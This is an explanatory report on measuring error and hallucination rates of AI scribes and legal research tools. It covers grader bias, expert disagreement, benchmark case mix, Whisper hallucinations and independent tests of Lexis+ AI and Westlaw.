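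*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that an AI grader can rank two models in the wrong order, even after its scores are corrected. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of labelled answers put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers and noticeably better on Qwen's. Using separate labelled answers for each model put Gemma ahead again, but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and making a weaker claim if they are poor or differ between models. A vendor that compares two versions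 should therefore have experts check a sample of outputs from each.

### Splitting a document into checkable statements

A single verdict on a summary with 30 facts gives little information about which facts are wrong, so graders of long texts often split them into short statements and check each one. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Stanford that does this for summaries of hospital stays. A language model first rewrites the summary as simple claims, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The system splits the rest of the patient's record in the same way and retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts for each claim. The model then decides whether those facts support the claim, fail to support it or do not address it. It marked the septic shock claim "Not Supported" because, according to the record, doctors had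 intubated the patient for a procedure.

The test of VeriFact used 13,290 statements from human-written and AI-written summaries for 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and a majority vote decided most of the final labels. On the AI-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact agreed with the final labels on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

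Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check facts, but the figures are not directly comparable. The clinicians' figures measure agreement between two individuals, while VeriFact's measure agreement with a majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes. As a rough guide, if there were only two labels and clinicians made mistakes independently, two clinicians who each matched the truth 94% of the time would agree about 88.5% of the time. Under these assumptions, VeriFact is worse than a typical clinician on single claims and about equal on sentences. It is still useful because it can check thousands of statements without fatigue.

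A high agreement rate is also weak evidence that a grader catches errors. If 95% of statements are supported, a grader that approves everything will agree with the experts 95% of the time and find no errors. A buyer should ask what share of the statements that experts marked "Not Supported" the grader also flagged.

An error rate also depends on how a system splits the text. Splitting the summaries into single claims produced 2.2 times as many statements as splitting them into sentences, which changes the denominator. *FactEHR* compared how several language models split 2,168 clinical notes and found that some produced fewer and less consistent facts than others. Splitting can also create errors. One summary said that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, together showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. VeriFact's model turned this into the claim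 that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye. A vendor that reports errors per fact should therefore use the same splitting method for both versions.

VeriFact can't find omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains. It also treats the patient's record as true, so it will approve a summary that repeats a mistake from the record.

### When experts disagree

Experts' labels are the standard for judging both the product and the grader, but experts often disagree about errors. Three clinicians labelled individual claims from AI-written summaries. When at least one of them chose "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time. If one clinician objects and the other two agree, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%. So a lone objection was probably typical, and all three clinicians rarely objected to the same claim. A lone objector may be wrong,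 or may be the only one who found the relevant line in a long record.

The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers can change the measured error rate severalfold. Suppose 2% of statements are wrong, and each of three reviewers independently catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 3% of the correct statements. If one objection is enough to count a statement as an error, the measured rate will be 10.5%. If two reviewers must object, it will be 1.8%. The second figure is closer to the truth, but the two-reviewer rule still misses about a fifth of the real errors, which false alarms partly offset in the total. A vendor should report the rule it used and how often reviewers disagreed. In the VeriFact study, the three clinicians each gave a different label to 478 statements. Two other physicians then reviewed those statements, and discussed them with a third if they disagreed.

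Reviewers who know which version wrote a note may unintentionally be more lenient with the one they expect to be better. Blinding prevents this by hiding the source. The clinicians who labelled statements for Chung and colleagues could not see whether a person or a model had written the summary, which was especially important because they also co-wrote the study. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, the resident doctors who edited summaries also did not know the source. A buyer can remove the branding and dates from both versions' outputs and shuffle them before review, though reviewers may still guess the source if one version has a recognizable style.

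Expert checking is slow. The VeriFact clinicians spent 1,618 hours on their labels, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, to make the 300,000 checks needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000. This assumes that no second clinician reviews the judgements.

### Combining expert and machine grading

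Because of this cost, several recent methods combine a small sample graded by experts with a large one graded by a machine. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed one to test whether a product's error rate is below a fixed limit. The expert-graded sample provides estimates of how often the machine catches real errors and how often it flags correct outputs. The method uses these rates to convert the limit on real errors into a limit on flagged outputs. It then lowers the second limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples, so that a product whose real error rate is too high has only a small chance of passing.

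Suppose a hospital will accept errors in at most 5% of notes. Its experts grade 500 random notes, and a second grader, which flags 90% of notes with errors and wrongly flags 3% of notes without them, checks 10,000 more. If exactly 5% of a product's notes had errors, this grader would flag about 7.4% of them all. To allow for uncertainty, the hospital passes the product only if the grader flags fewer than about 6%, which corresponds to a true error rate of 3.4%.

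In this example, the 10,000 machine grades don't help, because the grader's false alarms add as much uncertainty as the extra notes remove. If the hospital had used only the experts' 500 verdicts, the product would still have needed a measured rate below 3.4% to pass. With a grader that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the machine grades do help, and a product can pass with a measured rate of up to 4.1%.

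Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from experts grading a random sample of the same size as the one used to calibrate the grader. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise only when between 17% and 83% of outputs are wrong. For an error rate of 1%, both have to be about 99%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition, though a weaker model did on an easier task. An imperfect grader helps least when error rates are low, as vendors of clinical and legal products usually claim theirs are.

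Prediction-powered inference avoids some of this loss. It starts from the experts' error rate and adds a weighted difference between the share of outputs the grader flagged in the large sample and the share it flagged in the experts' sample. Suppose experts find errors in 5% of 500 notes. The grader flags 8% of those notes but only 7% of the full 10,000, which suggests that the experts' sample happened to contain slightly more errors than usual. With a weight of 0.6, the one-point difference lowers the estimate to 4.4%. The weight depends on the grader's accuracy, and for a useless grader it falls to zero, leaving the experts' figure. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found a refined version of this method more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that the basic method gives biased results if the experts' sample has a different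 error rate from the outputs being measured, for example because someone added errors to it. A buyer whose experts grade a random sample from the product under test can use prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a sample with added errors, provided the grader detects them at the same rate as the product's own.

Another approach lets the grader decline to judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that searches the web when it is uncertain and passes the case to a human if it is still uncertain. The method keeps the grader's error rate below a chosen limit, but only on the cases it judges. The researchers left out the human review and excluded the unresolved cases. A hospital that did the same would probably exclude its hardest notes.

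### When the reference database is incomplete

Citation checking seems easier to automate because a program can look up each citation in a database, but the result depends on the database, which may not include every real citation. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much this matters. Ovcharov, who works for a legal AI company in Kyiv, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to each of four commercial models and extracted the statute articles cited in their 400 answers. A program then looked up each article in two versions of a database of citations from Ukrainian court decisions. The two versions were built ten weeks apart.

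| | May 2026 database | Later database |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | about 467,000 | 331 million |
| Citations not found, by model | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Best-scoring model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Nova Pro |

An earlier version of the paper reported the higher rates as hallucination. They were believable because they resembled a published rate for American legal research tools. Ovcharov then checked both databases against a separate register of legislation. The May database had flagged 54 different citations in the answers of a fifth system, and all 54 were real articles. The later database flagged four articles cited by the four models. Two were fabricated, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. A third was real, but no court decision in the database had cited it. The fourth may have been repealed, but Ovcharov could not confirm this.

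The May database missed real law because it contained only the articles cited in its small sample of decisions. If a database holds a random one in 700 citation records, an article that courts have cited 1,000 times has a 76% chance of appearing in it, and one cited 100 times has a 13% chance. When Ovcharov simulated smaller databases by removing records from the large one, the results came within about two percentage points of the May scores on average. A model scored lower for citing real articles that courts cite less often. For example, one answer about customs violations cited the six consecutive articles that govern them, none of which were in the May database.

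Neither database was enough to rank the models, because with 100 questions, no difference between any two models was larger than chance could explain. Checks against the larger database were reliable for individual citations, but nearly all the citations passed. The legal answers could still be wrong, since a real article may be out of date or may not support the claim it is cited for. The results cover Ukrainian statutes, and Ovcharov expects the problem to be worse in countries such as the United States, where lawyers mainly cite cases and case databases are less complete.

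The fifth system was a legal assistant that searched the same collection of court decisions from which both databases came. It scored higher than all four general models on each database, but this was almost inevitable because it drew its citations from the collection used to check them. A legal publisher that checks its research assistant against its own library has the same problem. A firm should ask which database the vendor used, how many decisions it covered and on what date, and should look up a sample of the flagged and unflagged citations in another source.

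## Why error rates change between a benchmark and real use

An upgrade can halve an AI scribe's error rate on the vendor's benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, and make little difference in a hospital that buys it. This can happen even if both measure the rate correctly, because the overall rate is a weighted average over the types of case that the product meets:

overall rate = sum over case types of (share of cases × error rate on that type)

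Suppose the upgrade cuts the share of notes with an error from 4% to 1% for routine consultations and leaves it at 15% for hard ones. Routine consultations make up 90% of the vendor's benchmark but only half of the hospital's consultations. The old version's error rate on the benchmark is therefore 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 15% = 5.1%.

| | Old version | New version | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's mix (90% routine, 10% hard) | 5.1% | 2.4% | 53% |
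| Hospital's mix (50% routine, 50% hard) | 9.5% | 8.0% | 16% |

Both reductions are correct. Hard cases cause most of the hospital's errors, and the upgrade did nothing for them.

The mix of routine and hard cases can also reverse a ranking. If one scribe makes errors in 1% of routine notes and 20% of hard ones, and another makes them in 3% and 10%, the first has the lower error rate on the vendor's mix (2.9% against 3.7%) but the higher rate on the hospital's (10.5% against 6.5%). Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found such a reversal among six speech recognition services, using October 2023 transcripts of speakers with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. OpenAI's Whisper made the third-fewest errors for people with a mild form and the most for people with the most severe form, though that group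 had only 12 speakers.

A gap between two error rates may come from different marking standards rather than different cases. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of the notes they sampled failed, depending on the standard applied. By comparison, changing the mix of cases in the example above could only move the new version's rate between 1% and 15%. A buyer should check that both rates were produced under the same marking rules before looking for other causes.

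### Noise and interruptions

Benchmarks for AI scribes often use clean recordings or finished transcripts. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how noise affects the final note. They mixed background sound into recordings of 272 simulated consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same two models, Whisper for the transcript and Alibaba's Qwen3 for the structured note. Mild, steady noise like that in an office or cafeteria raised the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) by only 0.71 percentage points. But the share of notes scored as unsafe roughly doubled, from 13.6% to about 27%.

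A few mistranscribed words can cause most of the harm. In one noisy transcript, "the last two hours" of intense pain became two days. In another, a patient who could climb three or four flights of stairs before feeling breathless was recorded as managing only three or four steps. Background speech was far worse than steady noise, because other people's words can end up in the transcript. With speech in the background, 67% of notes were unsafe at the lowest volume tested and 92% at the highest. Adding a step that deleted safety-related statements with no matching quotation in the transcript cut the 92% to 71%, but made the notes somewhat less complete.

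An automated grader scored these notes. The pipeline was a research system without whatever noise filtering a commercial scribe has, so products may cope better. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated all six products it compared as excellent with background noise. Ratings ranged from excellent to poor with interruptions, and from good to poor with several speakers. But the noise rating reflected whether the scribe kept irrelevant sounds out of the note, and a scribe could do that and still write "days" instead of "hours". TechTarget reports another study in which AI scribes performed less consistently than clinicians when there was background noise or people wore face masks.

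Interruptions are probably the larger gap in existing benchmarks. Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, compared two English-language test sets with one in Hindi. The English sets contained almost no interruptions, and the clinician spoke about twice as many words as the patient. In the Hindi set, interruptions occurred in 12% of turns and patients spoke slightly more than clinicians. All three sets are simulated and may be tidier than conversations in a real clinic.

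Real consultations also include people the benchmark leaves out. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the discussion ended up in the note.

### Pauses and the Whisper studies

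OpenAI promoted Whisper as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to Fortune (2024). The best-known test of that claim is now dated, but it shows how an average can hide the results for one group of speakers. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short clips of people with and without aphasia through Whisper in April and May 2023. They counted a hallucination when the transcript contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and the transcript continued with instructions to combine softened butter in a large mixing bowl.

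Whisper hallucinated on 1.4% of the clips overall, with a rate of 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. On clips like these, a stroke clinic would have seen a rate about 40% higher than a clinic whose patients all spoke fluently. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. Silence or background sound filled 41% of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others, and Whisper was more likely to hallucinate on clips where that share was larger. About 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something Koenecke and colleagues considered harmful, such as violence or an invented health condition.

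These rates are probably too low. The researchers looked for differences between two runs of the same clip, so they missed any hallucination that came out the same both times. Mei and colleagues later used longer clips from the same archive. Speakers with aphasia supplied about 70% of those clips and 53 of the 56 confirmed Whisper hallucinations. Neither study found hallucinations in rival services. The earlier study is weak evidence that rivals hallucinate less, because the researchers tested them only on clips where Whisper had failed, and a rival might fail on different ones.

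This mattered to hospitals because Nabla, a medical scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million doctor visits by 2024, according to reporting cited by Mei and colleagues.

Later work on Whisper shows how much a hallucination rate can depend on the recordings chosen. If a clip contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any text is a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) got 86.9% from the same version on their own test set, then cut the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals. A vendor that started from the 86.9% could advertise a reduction of more than two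 thirds, but buyers would learn almost nothing from it about errors in consultations, where somebody is usually talking.

### Specialties, languages and jurisdictions missing from the test

A benchmark doesn't measure the error rate for types of cases it leaves out. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations of AI scribes have looked mainly at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Specialty alone may affect the error rate a great deal. The review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* lists word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation, about 25% in mental health and 71% for emergency department notes. Some of the systems are old, and the studies differ in more than specialty, so these figures overstate the differences a hospital would see between departments today.

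In *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), one person read 100 published surgical case reports aloud and eight systems transcribed them. Even without noise or a second speaker, between 30% and 68% of transcripts, depending on the system, contained at least one error that could mislead a reader and affect care. The figure was 54% for Heidi, 62% for Tortus and 68% for Dragon Medical One. The test covers only transcription, a stage that Tortus's own study left out. A scribe's note-writing step might repair some of these errors or add others.

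The best-performing pipeline used a second model, GPT-5, to correct the transcript. GPT-5 fixed 51 of 89 clinically significant errors and introduced four, one of which replaced "malformation" with "malignant". It could restore "flucloxacillin", an antibiotic, from a garbled drug name because the case described an infection that the drug treats. It often left wrong numbers uncorrected, such as 6% for 60%, presumably because nothing in the surrounding text contradicted them.

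This kind of repair may explain why studies of accents seem to conflict. *Accents Still Confuse AI*, a 2025 preprint, found that Whisper made significantly more transcription errors for non-native English speakers, and that GPT-4o's corrections recovered the lost accuracy. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, also from 2025, found no significant difference between accents in the errors in finished summaries. Omissions were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real difference. A hospital with many non-native speakers should ask for results from the whole product, because a transcription test alone may overstate the problem.

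For many languages, there is little evidence a hospital can ask vendors for. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organizations that build or deploy AI scribes in India, where a consultation may mix two languages within a sentence and relatives often speak for the patient. Each organization used its own data and measures, so a hospital choosing between them has no common figure to compare. One tracked errors in medical keywords, another tracked mainly cost and speed, and a third relied on clinicians' ratings and edits.

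In law, the equivalent gap is a jurisdiction or type of party missing from the test. The appeal deadline discussed earlier is normally 30 days, but 60 when a federal agency is involved. If 5% of the deadline questions in a test involved an agency, a tool that always answers "30 days" would be wrong 5% of the time on those deadline questions. It would be wrong every time for a firm that only represents veterans against the Department of Veterans Affairs.

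### Whether a specialized model helps

A model trained on medical text may not hallucinate less in a hospital than a general model. Kim and colleagues found that medical models hallucinated more than general ones on tests designed to provoke hallucination. One test asks the model to judge and justify a suggested answer that may be wrong. Another offers multiple-choice options that are all wrong, and a third asks nonsensical medical questions. In the revised version of the study, which covers seven general and four medical models, the median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

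The choice of models limits what this result can show. In the first version, from March 2025, the general models included OpenAI's o1-preview, o3-mini and GPT-4o, several of Google's Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1, which were among the strongest then available. The medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all built on older open models from Meta's LLaMA family. The general models may have done better because they were newer and more capable, regardless of the effect of medical training. Isolating that effect would require comparing each medical model with the general model it was built from. In addition, none of the models tested was a commercial scribe or chart summariser.

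The comparison shows that a medical label and a good score on ordinary medical questions are both poor evidence that a model hallucinates less. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) gives the same two medians and reports that the medical models scored slightly higher on general performance, 88.7% to 85.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. It recommends that buyers ask for results on tests specific to hallucination, whichever kind of model the vendor uses.

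### Leaked questions and short documents

A test question has leaked if it was in the model's training data. Leaked questions change the measured error rate in the same way as case mix, with "leaked" and "new" as the two types. If a model gets 2% of leaked questions wrong and 10% of new ones, and half the benchmark has leaked, the measured rate is 6%. A law firm's questions about its own clients' affairs are all new, so the model would get 10% of them wrong.

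Outsiders can rarely prove that test data leaked into a model's training data, because they can't inspect the training data, but they can judge whether a leak was possible. Twelve of the thirteen datasets of medical conversations surveyed by Jaiswal and colleagues are public, so they may be in the training data of any model trained after their release. The thirteenth, a set of 162 recordings from a teaching hospital, is the only one that records real consultations. Koenecke and colleagues used recordings licensed only for research, which they thought unlikely to be in Whisper's training data. Tuning a product's instructions on the test cases, as Tortus did, can have a similar effect without a leak.

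A vendor that tests on short documents will also report a lower error rate per document. In four of the eight systems tested by O'Kane and colleagues, each extra 100 words of dictation roughly tripled the odds of a clinically significant error. If a transcript had an even chance of containing one, another 100 words would raise that chance to about 75%. The other four systems showed no clear effect of length, so a buyer can't assume that length affects every product the same way. Chart summarisers have a different problem with long patient records, because the software may not read the whole record. One audited product used very little of it.

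### False premises and badly phrased questions

Test questions are usually well formed and come with correct documents, which is often not the case in real use. Researchers at Mount Sinai planted a single false recommendation in real discharge summaries and put more than a million prompts to nine language models (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Study*). One altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models repeated this as if it were ordinary medical guidance.

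A benchmark that treats the record as true would pass that output. The same applies to AI scribes, which copied interpreters' mistakes into the notes in the simulated English and Spanish visits of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*. A benchmark without interpreters will underestimate these errors in the records of a hospital with many interpreted visits.

Legal research assistants get questions with false premises, such as the one about the fictional Judge Wilgarten. They also depend more on phrasing than scribes do, because the user writes the question. Kim and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a medical question reduced hallucinations in many models. A vendor's staff know which wordings work, while a new associate may leave out the jurisdiction or the date. Some legal survey tools also limit the length of a query. A firm will learn more by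 testing a tool on questions its lawyers have actually typed, including careless ones.

### Silent updates

A benchmark result applies to one version of a product, and vendors can change the product without telling users. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran 187 clips that had previously caused Whisper to hallucinate, and only 12 still did. Clips chosen because they failed will usually do somewhat better on a rerun by chance, but 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs, so chance can't explain a fall this large. The researchers attribute it to updates to Whisper in late November. They also found one new hallucination in a random sample of 250 clips.

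Although this change helped users, another could harm them. A buyer can detect either kind by rerunning a fixed set of its own cases at intervals. It should record the date of each run, since the vendor may not give a version number.

### Estimating the rate on a buyer's own cases

A buyer can correct a vendor's figure for case mix if the vendor gives error counts by case type. To define the types, the buyer first chooses a few features that probably affect the error rate and that both sides can identify. For an AI scribe, these might be specialty, visit length, the number of people in the room and whether an interpreter is present. For a legal research assistant, they might be jurisdiction, area of law and whether the question concerns settled law or a recent change.

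A buyer can use its own records to estimate what share of its work falls into each type. A hospital's appointment system usually records the specialty and often the language, and staff can classify a random sample of visits for anything it doesn't record. A law firm can sort a sample of past research queries in the same way. With 400 randomly chosen visits, a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The buyer then multiplies each share by the vendor's error rate for that type and adds up the results to estimate the overall error rate in its own use.

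The result is often much less certain than the vendor's headline figure. Suppose the vendor in the first example tested each version on 1,000 different consultations, 900 routine and 100 hard. The margins below are 95% intervals.

| | Vendor's mix | Hospital's mix |
|---|---|---|
| New version's error rate | 2.4% ± 0.9 points | 8.0% ± 3.5 points |
| Reduction from the old version | 2.7 ± 1.6 points | 1.5 ± 5.0 points |

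The test is good evidence of an improvement on the vendor's mix of cases. It doesn't show whether errors would fall at the hospital, because half of the hospital's estimate is based on only 100 hard cases. If the vendor had tested 500 cases of each type, the margin of error on the hospital's 8.0% would shrink from 3.5 points to 1.6 without testing more cases overall. A buyer with many hard cases should ask how many the vendor tested.

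Reweighting can't supply an error rate for a type of case that the vendor never tested. Suppose a fifth of a hospital's visits use an interpreter, and the vendor tested the scribe only on visits without one. If the scribe makes errors in 3% of notes from visits without an interpreter, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 22.4%. The hospital's own testing should start with the interpreter visits.

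Reweighting also does not correct for differences within a type. A routine visit in a noisy clinic may produce more errors than a routine visit in the vendor's recordings. Epic's sepsis prediction model performed much worse at an outside hospital than in the company's own figures. Logs are also biased, because they cover the work people did before the tool arrived. Clinicians may switch a scribe off for difficult consultations, which leaves it with an easier mix of visits than the one in the logs, and lawyers may ask an AI assistant questions they would never have typed into a search box. After a few weeks of use, the buyer should draw a new sample from the tool's own logs and repeat the calculation.

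## Independent tests of legal research products

In 2023 and early 2024, legal publishers told lawyers that searching a trusted database had largely solved hallucination. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought, promised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations in Westlaw's research tool "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, found that none of the companies had published evidence for these claims, and designed a test of them.

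### The Stanford and Yale study

The team assembled 202 legal queries and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running them, so that nobody could accuse it of keeping only the ones the products failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation materials. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

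The researchers pasted each query by hand into a new conversation. They ran Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. For comparison, they put the same queries to GPT-4 Turbo without search.

Legal experts graded the answers in two steps. They first marked an answer incorrect if it contained any false statement, and correct if it was true, even if it covered only part of the question. They then checked whether the citations in correct answers supported the main claims. An answer was "accurate" if it was correct and properly cited, and a "hallucination" if it was incorrect or misgrounded, meaning that its citations did not support its main claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations were "incomplete". Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict 85%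 of the time.

The last column of this table leaves out the incomplete answers and is calculated from the others.

| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the queries, more than any of the three products. But the two Thomson Reuters products left more questions unanswered than GPT-4 did, and the researchers found that the answers these products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Lexis+ AI was significantly better than both Thomson Reuters products, even after allowing for refusals.

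The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favors the legal products. GPT-4 had no documents to work from, and the researchers told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" so that it would give citations and definite statements they could compare with the products' answers. That instruction probably discouraged it from admitting uncertainty. The comparison is evidence that a legal product was better than a model without documents in 2024, but it doesn't show whether the product was better than a general chatbot that could search the web.

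Part of Westlaw's high rate may come from its longer answers, since one false statement was enough to fail an answer. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate on complete answers would have risen from 21% to roughly 31%. On that rough estimate, length explains a little under half of the gap between the two products. A lawyer still has to check the whole answer, and a longer one takes more time.

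The errors were often basic. Westlaw's tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying fraudulent loans. In another answer, it described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, without mentioning that the court had struck the law down in that case. Each of these cases exists, so a check for invented citations would not have caught any of these errors.

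The causes of hallucination differed between products. The researchers attributed 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations to faulty reasoning, often about relevant sources. The most common problem for Lexis+ AI was poor retrieval, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. False premises caused fewer errors than expected, and accuracy was highest on queries that contained them. Lexis+ AI, for example, correctly identified the mistaken premise in a question about a filing deadline. The researchers' explanations are partly guesswork because they could not see which documents the software had passed to the model.

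The study used deliberately hard questions, and only the vendors know what their customers actually ask, so it wasn't designed to estimate how often a typical lawyer would get a hallucinated answer. But a few dozen clear failures on reasonable legal questions are enough to disprove a claim that a product avoids hallucinations, even if the questions aren't a representative sample, and the study found them in every product it tested.

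### The dispute over which product was tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which was arguably the wrong choice. The product searches guides written by the company's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes a researcher would normally need. That largely explains why it failed to give a complete answer to 62% of the queries. Critics said Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was the fair comparison with Lexis+ AI.

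The criticism was reasonable, but the researchers could not test the Westlaw tool at first because Thomson Reuters had refused them access. They also noted that the company marketed Practical Law as a way to "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently" across all major practice areas. They added the Westlaw results once the company gave them access. The Westlaw tool, which the critics preferred, gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI and almost twice as many hallucinated ones.

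Mike Dahn, who led Westlaw's product management, replied that the company's internal tests had found AI-Assisted Research to be about 90% accurate on the questions customers typically ask. That figure and the study's 42% could both be true, because the two tests used different questions and the study's figure excludes incomplete answers as well as wrong ones. A lawyer can't tell how much of the gap comes from each difference without the company's questions and marking rules.

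LexisNexis narrowed its promise when it released a "second generation" of Lexis+ AI later in 2024, saying that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The study's 17% hallucination rate doesn't contradict this narrower promise. Magesh and colleagues point out that even a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would satisfy it. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI, in 2024, had cited cases dated 2025, which would break even the narrower promise.

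All these figures describe products as they were in spring 2024. Answers changed during the study, particularly those from Lexis+ AI, and the researchers say their results do not cover its second generation. A rival's salesperson who quotes the 33% today is describing software more than two years old, and a vendor that says it has since fixed the problem needs new evidence. The researchers have kept a random half of their dataset private for future tests, so that vendors can't pass just by correcting their products' answers to the published questions.

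### The test of fifty-state surveys

Lawyers often need to know how a rule varies between states, and the same two companies also sell tools that they say can survey all fifty in minutes. A newer study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), tested these tools on unemployment insurance law. Its answer key came from a US Department of Labor reference work that federal attorneys spend more than six months compiling each year. An earlier project had turned that work into 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Alabama may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits.

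The Stanford team compared the two products with a standard retrieval system from the earlier project and with STARA, a research tool that some team members had helped build.

| | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering yes | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Standard retrieval system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
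| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The two commercial products have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. When asked which states let workers qualify for benefits using an alternative period of past earnings, Westlaw AI named 49 states, including 37 of the 38 on the official list. Lexis+ AI named 19, including only 15 of the 38. A lawyer could start with the Westlaw AI list and remove the wrong entries, but would have to read the law of nearly every state to do so. The Lexis+ AI list is shorter and more reliable, but it wouldn't help the lawyer find the 23 missing states.

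Westlaw AI's wrong answers were often misgrounded, citing real provisions on a related subject. For the food stamp question it wrongly named 20 states, in some cases because it treated a law about deducting child support as if it covered food stamps. Lexis+ AI's errors were more often omissions, and its answers could change with the way the question was asked. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions, selecting three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of the answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

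The table lists a 50% score for always answering yes, which makes Westlaw AI look slightly better than it was on the original answer key. Suppose the true answer is yes for a share p of the questions. Westlaw AI correctly answered yes to 91% of those, so it missed 0.09p. Half of its yes answers were wrong, so it also wrongly answered yes on about 0.91p. These errors add up to about p, and since it was wrong on 42% of questions, p must be about 42%. The other tools' figures imply the same share. Always answering yes would then score about 42%, and always answering no about 58%, the same as Westlaw AI. The 50% in the table probably reflects a corrected key with more yes answers.

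The key needed correcting because the federal attorneys had missed some provisions, including nine in Michigan alone. The researchers checked all 181 answers that were yes in STARA's results but no in the key, and found that STARA was right on 135. Correcting the key raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

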